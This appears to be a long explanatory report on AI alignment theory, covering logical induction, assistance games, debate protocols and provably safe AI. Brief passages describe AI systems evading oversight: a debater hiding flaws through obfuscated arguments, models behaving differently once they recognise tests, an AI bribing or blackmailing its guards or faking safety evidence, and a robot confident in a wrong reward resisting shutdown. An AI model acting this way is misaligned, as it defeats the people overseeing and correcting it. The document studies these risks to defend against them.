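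From 2013 its main research was agent foundations, which tried to describe mathematically how an ideal agent with limited computing power would reason and choose. One problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Another was how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself, which it would need to do before designing its own successor.

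The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy starts from learning theory, in which researchers prove how quickly a program can learn. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to prove bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. Standard proofs assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, which is unrealistic when the world is far more complicated than the learner. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory, infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the environment unspecified. If every second number in a sequence is zero and the others follow no pattern the learner can find, the learner can rely on the zeros and plan for the worst case on the rest. This work has produced theorems about idealized learners, but no method for training large neural networks.

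Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on formal explanations of what networks do. Suppose a network causes harm only when two internal signals occur together, and each occurs once in 100,000 inputs. If the signals are independent, a million tests would almost certainly reveal no harm, but someone who understands the mechanism can multiply the two rates and estimate that harm occurs once in ten billion inputs. ARC calls this a heuristic argument. It is weaker than a proof because someone may later find that the signals tend to occur together and revise the estimate. This makes it a form of nonmonotonic reasoning. The hard part is finding such arguments automatically for networks with billions of parameters.

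### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

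The five MIRI researchers treated a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 15% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 15 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover settles one sentence after another. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits.

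Suppose the reasoner keeps charging 15 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7, even as n grows. As far as anyone can tell, one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share per digit makes an average of 5 cents on each. That comes to about $50 over 1,000 digits, and the profit keeps growing without limit. The criterion rules out such unlimited profit, so the price has to approach 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

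Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm satisfies the criterion, provided the formal language is rich enough to describe computations. They also proved that many other properties follow from the criterion. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns patterns in mathematical statements long before the theorem prover reaches them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

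The algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it adds another trader from an endless list, then searches by brute force for prices that leave the group almost no way to profit. It has no method for prioritizing questions, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. Its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". No public evidence shows that any laboratory trains or tests models with it.

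### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a formal definition of the alignment problem as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts by assigning probabilities to what the human might want, and learns from what the human does. People now usually call this an assistance game.

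Earlier methods inferred a person's goals by assuming that the person was doing a task as well as possible. A robot that adopted those goals as its own might watch its owner drink coffee every morning and try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's only goal is for the human to get what the human wants. The human also has a reason to teach the robot, even if that means doing the task less well.

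In one example, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples, without knowing by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that the human values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gains 4.1 from the robot's move after giving up 0.02 on their own.

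In the optimal solution, the human makes one item of each kind when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At θ = 41/92, a staple is worth 51/92, so 92 staples are worth 51, the same as 51 items of each kind.

This example proves that a robot can misread people if it assumes they are only trying to do the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes the game exponentially easier to solve than cooperative games in which each player has private observations. But *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, notes that exact solutions are hard to find in practice and treats the formulation mainly as a theoretical tool and a basis for practical methods.

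The optimal solution also assumes that the players can agree on their strategies in advance, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality". And the robot's list of possible rewards has to include the right one, which affects whether the robot accepts correction. A robot that is unsure of the reward has a reason to let a person switch it off, because reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is doing something unwanted. It loses that reason if it becomes confident in a wrong reward.

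Training from human feedback, which laboratories use for their chatbots, resembles an assistance game in that nobody has to write down the reward. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that this network scores highly. But developers usually treat the predicted score as the objective, so the chatbot gains nothing in training by staying unsure about what people want, unless raters happen to reward that. Raters also don't choose answers strategically to teach the chatbot. Laboratories did not get their method by solving assistance games, and none has announced that it trains its main models as players in one.

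### Debate

Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge. Suppose the first AI has written a long change to a program, and the second says that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that depends on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number instead of reading all the code.

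"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to prove that a judge with limited computing power can settle problems far beyond their own ability if both debaters play optimally. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, which their opponents can exploit.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described one way to do this, which she called an obfuscated argument. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows that x is not prime, so both sides know that one of these claims is false. But neither can find out which, because factoring x would take far too long. The honest debater has to challenge a range at random and will almost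 certainly choose one that contains no factor.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into a few subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, says which, and divides that subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly. If the prover was right about the direction, it earns points according to how wrong the estimator was, and later rounds count for more.

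If one subclaim in ten is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. Repeating this one level down reduces the error to 0.01, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under these rules, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. They also proved that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average with not much more computing power, even when the argument isn't stable. Both results assume that the human is right about the small claim at the end.

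An argument is ρ-stable if the following holds at every step: when each answer to a subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To reverse the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong. If a quarter are wrong, and each is equally likely to be among them, then each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. An argument with 20 steps that all have to be right is more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has up to a 20% chance of changing, so ρ is 20.

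The stability requirement rules out some correct arguments, because the estimator can defeat a fragile argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed margin is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/160,000 for ρ = 20. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The method is therefore best suited to arguments that divide into a few subclaims at a time and rest on much overlapping evidence.

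The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who had since joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. This was an ordinary mistake for new mathematics, but a laboratory that had relied on the first version would have had less assurance than it thought.

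Debate is closer to practice than logical induction. Two of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and several teams have run experiments in which language models both debate and judge. Some of these experiments gave more accurate judgements on standard datasets. But no laboratory has announced that it trains its released models with the prover-estimator rules.

### Whether rationality has a simple theory

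Much of the disagreement over this research is about whether a simple theory of ideal rationality exists. Researchers call the belief that one does "realism about rationality". They usually frame the question as whether rationality is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define an object's momentum in one short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for it, because an animal's fitness depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

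Studying perfectly rational agents should reveal a lot about real ones if intelligence is like momentum, which physicists can study with frictionless planes. If intelligence is more like biological fitness, the perfect case may not even make sense, and a biologist wouldn't learn much from imagining an animal with infinitely many offspring. Critics who think intelligence is like fitness say researchers should start with existing minds, including people and trained networks, which look messy.

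Defenders of agent foundations reply that their work doesn't require intelligence to be as precise a concept as momentum. They argue that the theory of evolution helped biologists enormously even though fitness is an imprecise concept, and that a comparable theory of agents would be worth having. They also deny that they study only ideal reasoners. Logical induction, for example, describes a reasoner that hasn't had time to work everything out. The critics answer that its inventors still started with an ideal and tried to make it realistic, which may not work if the ideal was the wrong starting point.

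Logical induction gives both sides some evidence. One short criterion implies a remarkable number of properties of good reasoning, as one would expect if rationality had a simple theory. But the only known algorithm is impractical, and the theorems don't show that any working system reasons similarly. AIXI left the same gap between an elegant definition and anything an engineer could build.

Even someone who is sure that a simple theory exists can justify the research as a way of reducing risk only if they also believe that the theory will apply to the systems companies build and that researchers will find it in time.

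### The 2016 review and the money that followed

In 2016, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assessed the quality and usefulness of this work. MIRI submitted five recent results. The foundation consulted four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, and two researchers who later co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah. It also paid seven professors and a graduate student for reviews, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

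The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for one paper on programs that reason about themselves. An early draft by Kosoy got very mixed reviews. Overall, Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, a scenario that now looks likely. Open Philanthropy rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year but still gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and few other people were working on the problem.

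MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made progress, without much longer discussions than there was time for. If so, the poor reviews are weaker evidence against the research. But the need for such long discussions is also a sign of isolation, since even sympathetic experts couldn't judge the work from the papers.

MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, when Open Philanthropy commissioned the outside reviews. The foundation later received a very positive review of that result from a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives this review as a main reason for a larger grant, although the advisers' opinions on balance still left the foundation sceptical.

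| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million |
| February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute and partners | First 60 grants from a fund for alignment research | £27 million available in total |
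| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |

By the time of the 2020 grant, MIRI was losing confidence. In 2017 it had started a second programme that involved more engineering, and in December 2020 its leaders wrote that the programme had "largely failed". They began to scale back alignment research around then and turned to public warnings and policy in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI's spending from 2019 to 2023, between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, totalled less than a tenth of the cost of the Fifth Generation project. The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to work independently.

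MIRI's leaders had concluded that theory would come too late, but still thought that building superintelligence without it would be catastrophic. They now want governments to stop the most advanced AI development. Donors have supported this new approach. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

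Other funders were meanwhile putting more money into theory. The British government's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for its first round, and the institute announced 60 grants in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. Only part of the money is for theory, because the fund also supports experimental work.

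In June 2026, members of the institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a small organization that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks, started a nonprofit. It launched as Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*) and is now called Resolution. Irving is its chief scientist. Its new agent foundations team includes Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who did similar research at MIRI.

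Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the largest grant, which is up to 320 times the $500,000 that the same funder gave MIRI in 2016. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to agree to it. The grant doesn't necessarily mean that the funder has changed its mind about agent foundations, because Resolution is also working on debate, learning theory and experiments, and expects AI to do much of the research. It is too early to judge the results.

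### How laboratories shape behaviour now

AI companies mostly shape their models' behaviour without a theory of agency. They describe in ordinary language how a model should act, in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the model using these principles and feedback on its answers. Then they test it. Nobody has to define honesty mathematically before training a model to be honest, so companies can start at once and change the document when something goes wrong.

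*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) describes the wider approach as several layers of defence, in which developers assess risks, design the system to behave well, and monitor it after release. Release decisions depend on the assessments. A developer might, for example, withhold a model if tests show that it could substantially help with cyberattacks. But the paper also reports that measurements of a model's values can change greatly with simple details of the experimental setup.

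Resolution calls most of these methods "essentially reactive". They work, but they give little insight into when they will fail, and good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that a model will behave well in situations developers can't control. The criticism is fair, but theorists don't yet have anything better to offer a company about to release a model. Resolution itself says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how people do deep learning at the largest scale.

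The plan is to prove that certain training methods lead to safe behaviour under stated assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, rather than to prove that neural networks themselves are safe. In debate, for example, if the estimator is good enough, a prover that often gives wrong answers can't keep its average reward above a known threshold. A company could therefore monitor the prover's average reward during training to check whether the debates were working. The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training can produce such an estimator, so the company would have to find that out first.

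## The case for proved safety guarantees, and the dispute over models and specifications

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI would let a system with unknown aims propose an action, but the action would take effect only after a separate program had checked a proof that the action was safe. This approach largely avoids the question of why an AI system would pursue the right aims, which alignment theorists want to answer.

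Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can find unsafe behaviour but can't establish that none remains. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Tests are also a poor guide if a system can recognise them and behave differently afterwards. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

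### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system sets the speed of a delivery cart in a warehouse. In the world model, the brakes slow the cart by 2 to 3 metres per second every second, and nobody steps out less than 5 metres ahead of it. The safety specification is that the cart must stop before it reaches a person. If we ignore reaction time, a cart moving at speed v and slowing at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop.

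The verifier has to assume the weakest brakes the model allows. If the AI proposes 4 metres per second, the cart needs 4 metres to stop, so the verifier approves. At 5 metres per second it needs 6.25 metres, so the verifier refuses. The check doesn't depend on how the AI chose the speed, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands.

A guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

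| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against scientific ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
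| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | Automated attacks based on the system's responses |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Tests that would eventually cover every input |
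| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains untested |
| 9 | | | A proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The level numbers aren't comparable between columns. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The written principles and test suites AI companies now use are mostly at the lower levels. One system can mix levels, for example by using exact physics for its sensors and a much rougher model of the people around it.

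### Proof against a capable adversary

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is probably the only way to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Such a system might bribe or blackmail the people guarding it, or fake evidence that it was safe, but it could not prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check. One checker for the Metamath system is about 300 lines of code. People would need to understand only the checker and the specification, even if an AI wrote the program and its proof.

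They want such checks at every stage where harm could occur. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. The design software would need a proof that its product was safe, computer chips would run only programs that came with proofs, and the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof too.

Their argument that proof is necessary relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If no proof exists that a computer with finitely many states keeps a secret, then there must be some way to make it leak the secret, and a capable adversary may find it.

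This reasoning applies only to the computer as the axioms describe it, and an attacker can use anything the axioms leave out. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to hardware and add sensors that erase cryptographic keys when someone tampers with a device. This would make attacks harder, but the sensors would also need a physical model, which could be wrong too.

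### Whether the model matches the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because a developer with a proof must still convince people that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather developers worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining whether it would.

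If someone spills oil on the warehouse floor, the brakes might slow the cart by only 1 metre per second every second. The cart would then need 8 metres to stop from the approved speed of 4 metres per second, and would hit a person standing 5 metres away even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An inspector can read the figure for the brakes and ask about oil, which would be much harder if the assumption were hidden in a trained network. This is a good answer for a short model but a weaker one for a model with a million lines, where the missing assumption may be just as hard to notice.

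They would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if the world stopped behaving as the model predicted. The cart could test its brakes every few minutes and slow to a crawl if they were weak. Critics respond that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. That is mostly an objection to the word "guaranteed", since engineers often use several protections at once. A more practical limitation is that the monitor has to detect the problem before harm occurs.

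Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the cart makes one decision per second and ε is 1 in 10,000. The formula guarantees at least a 99% chance of staying safe for 100 seconds, but only a 37% chance for 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a short period and verifying it again before the next. But 100 periods of 100 seconds carry the same total risk as one of 10,000 seconds, unless someone or something also checks the model between periods.

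### Incomplete physics and missing data

Other critics doubt that anyone can model the systems that matter most. In 2022, researchers simulated an unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. An accurate simulation would also need data about the starting state, and Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain.

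These critics point out that existing guarantees cover much less. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

Proponents answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. The cart's model gives a range for the brakes and a minimum distance for people, so nobody has to measure either precisely. Formal-methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation, meaning the model allows everything that can actually happen, and possibly more. A proof also doesn't always require a simulation. The energy of a frictionless pendulum never changes, so we can prove the maximum height it can reach without calculating its path. For human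 behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model allow a set of possible actions and that the verifier check that each one is safe.

It is hard to write a model that covers everything that can happen and still lets the verifier approve something useful. If the model allows people to step out at any distance from the cart, the only speed the verifier can approve is zero. Critics expect most models of human behaviour to rule out useful actions in this way. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the surroundings, for example with barriers that keep people at least 5 metres from the cart's path. That is practical in a warehouse but not in most places people live.

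Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But a guarantee needs a more complete model than a plan does, because it has to cover every route to harm, while a plan can succeed if the AI understands one route to its goal. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to audit.

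Programs can learn the model from data instead of having people write it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* cites research in which programs learned models with a measurable error, which a verifier could allow for. But Yu warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish safety, because mistakes in observing the world or carrying out an action can also lead to harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formal world models as a research priority and describes them as still "challenging to construct".

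### What the specification has to cover

The argument about DNA synthesis is partly about what to prove. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to want a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues also list a much easier goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a version proponents have since described, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine keeps to the list. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake.

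One of the framework's authors has suggested an intermediate test. A program would compare each protein that a sequence codes for with the proteins on the surface of human cells, and reject any that might help a virus enter them. The test would block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss other routes to harm, such as DNA inserted into cells by gene editing.

Software has a similar problem. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors against each other. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's database, because the proof would need a description of that database, including the flaw.

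Many specifications depend on words such as "harm" that have no exact definition. Developers can substitute something measurable, but a capable system may satisfy the measure and defeat its purpose. For example, a system that must keep complaints low could make it difficult to complain. Sometimes it is enough to specify how the whole system should behave without specifying each part. Engineers can define a collision exactly, even though they can't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The safety proof would then need a limit on how often the camera software misses pedestrians, and that figure would probably come from testing.

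Some proponents agree that the framework doesn't suit chatbots and recommend it for power grids and supply chains instead. Critics complain that supporters use these well-understood cases to argue that the idea is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair where someone presents proof as the only solution. But Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend other methods, and proved protection for power stations and laboratories could limit the damage from a hostile AI even if nobody could prove anything about the AI itself.

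### A risk calculation

Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, provided that the world model is right. There is a 2% chance that the model omits a relevant way for harm to happen, and if it does, harm is 10% likely. The total risk is

0.98 × 0.000001 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. More than 99.9% of this comes from the possibility that the model is incomplete. A better proof, with a limit of one in a billion, would make almost no difference, whereas halving the chance of an omission would halve the risk.

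Hatfield-Dodds could use this as an argument for threat modelling, since nearly all the remaining danger comes from what the developers failed to consider. He could also ask where the 2% came from, because no proof supplies it. Tegmark and Omohundro's own argument makes the result look worse. The 10% might be reasonable if harm happened by accident, but an adversary would search for the omission. If the adversary were certain to find it, the total risk would be 2%.

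Proponents would compare the result with the risk without a proof. If the dangers included in the model would then cause harm 5% of the time, the total risk would be about 5.1%, so the proof reduces it roughly 25-fold. A monitor that caught nine out of ten failures caused by omissions would reduce the remaining risk to about 0.02%. Proponents could add that developers can use the calculation to decide where to work next.

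Both answers are consistent with the arithmetic. The proof is worth having, but advertising the system as safe to one in a million would be misleading.

### What undecidability rules out

Some people argue that proved safety is impossible because no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open a safe if it finds one. Deciding whether that program is harmless would settle Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem.

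CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) explains why this doesn't make safety proofs pointless. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can likewise design particular programs so that proofs about them are possible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes the limit more precise by proving that any sound checker must reject or leave undecided some safe programs. One such program searches for the checker's approval of itself and takes the forbidden action, opening a safe, only if it finds that approval. A sound checker can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe. Such cases seem to be rare unless someone builds them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and running them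 for 128 steps was enough to expose every unsafe program he could identify.

An AI could deliberately write programs that confuse a checker. But if the checker rejects every program that lacks a proof, the downside is that some useful programs never run. The Linux operating system already applies this rule to certain small extension programs.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also claims that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases once they are complex enough, but his theorem doesn't establish this. It shows that a verifier can't prove that a case is both compliant and highly complex. The verifier may still be able to prove that the case is compliant. For example, a program can easily check that a number is even, however complicated its digits are.

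### How this compares with writing down common sense

Dalrymple and colleagues say Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, from 1961, was arguably the first system with separate parts for modelling the world, specifying a goal and checking the result. People who write world models face the qualification problem that McCarthy and Hayes met in their phone call example. After accounting for oil, they have to consider worn tyres, a sloping floor, a child asleep behind a box, and so on. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme, funds work on a common language for such models that can represent several kinds of uncertainty.

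The most important difference is that each model can cover a limited domain. A model of a power grid doesn't need to include what people know about string or peanut butter, and it can be useful before anyone has modelled anything else. Proponents hope to cover many areas of life by building many such models. The assumptions that connect the models would then need checking too. If the model of a data centre assumes a reliable grid, and the grid's model assumes that the data centre can reduce its demand quickly, both systems may fail together even though each proof is valid.

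Probability also helps with exceptions. The logicists could only assume that a phone call would normally succeed, but a world model can include a failure rate for the phone line without listing the individual causes. However, there may be little data for estimating that rate when failures are rare or deliberate.

Cyc's developers wrote most of their assertions by hand. Language models can now draft a world model as a program from scientific papers and engineering documents, and can look for cases where two versions disagree. If people still have to audit the result, much of their work shifts from writing to checking. An AI might draft 100,000 lines overnight, but an expert who can check 1,000 lines a day would need 100 working days, and would still have to notice what was missing.

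## Whether cheap machine-written proofs remove the old obstacle

Until recently, proving things about software took more labor than almost anyone could spare. The operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day per line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight lines of proof per line of code for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

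Specialists wrote both proofs in proof assistants, programs such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle in which a small trusted checker confirms every step. SMT solvers can automate some of the work. The programming language Dafny relies on them, but its users often have to supply hints such as loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. In a program that adds up a list, one invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. Most software developers have never learned to write these hints.

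In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change the economics of formal verification. A model may write nonsense, but the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

He was right about the effort involved. In 2024 mathematicians began writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which they expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude finished such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody needs to read them, because the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm this is the right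 statement, but few programs have a specification that short.

### Turning crash tests into proofs

The largest project so far avoided most of the work of writing specifications. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries covered by Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzz tests on open-source software, feeding programs huge numbers of odd files and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the file to a library.

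They converted the existing tests into formal specifications automatically. A fuzz test shows that the program survived the files it received, while the matching theorem states that it survives every file. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount of testing could give the same assurance.

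The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That comparison overstates the AI's achievement, since AI-written proofs may be much longer than necessary and "doesn't crash" is a far weaker property than the one seL4's developers proved, but nobody would have paid people to write these proofs.

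Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, which means the program could write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. These discoveries are good evidence that the proofs were worth attempting, regardless of the value of the guarantees.

The guarantees hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, code that a program loads as it starts, or faulty hardware. They also don't ensure that the output is correct, so an image library that returned a blank picture for every file without crashing would satisfy the theorem.

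Wrong answers of this kind are hard to find by any method. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs that break the unstated rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compared four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.

To prove more than the absence of crashes, the team needed a fuller specification. For the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, they used a published standard, RFC 1950, and Claude proved that the code follows it. They also generated an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Then they ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining programs, about 850,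 were all known edge cases. Running these tests was a sensible precaution because the proof shows only that the new interpreter matches the formal description, which could have been wrong.

### Bugs that survived 49,280 proofs

Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had AI agents write security software together with its proofs (*The Prover Is the Judge*, 2026). The agents wrote in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for verification. A tool called GNATprove turns the code and its specification into proof obligations, small statements that must all be true, and passes them to SMT solvers. The agents wrote nearly all of the 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove confirmed all 49,280 obligations.

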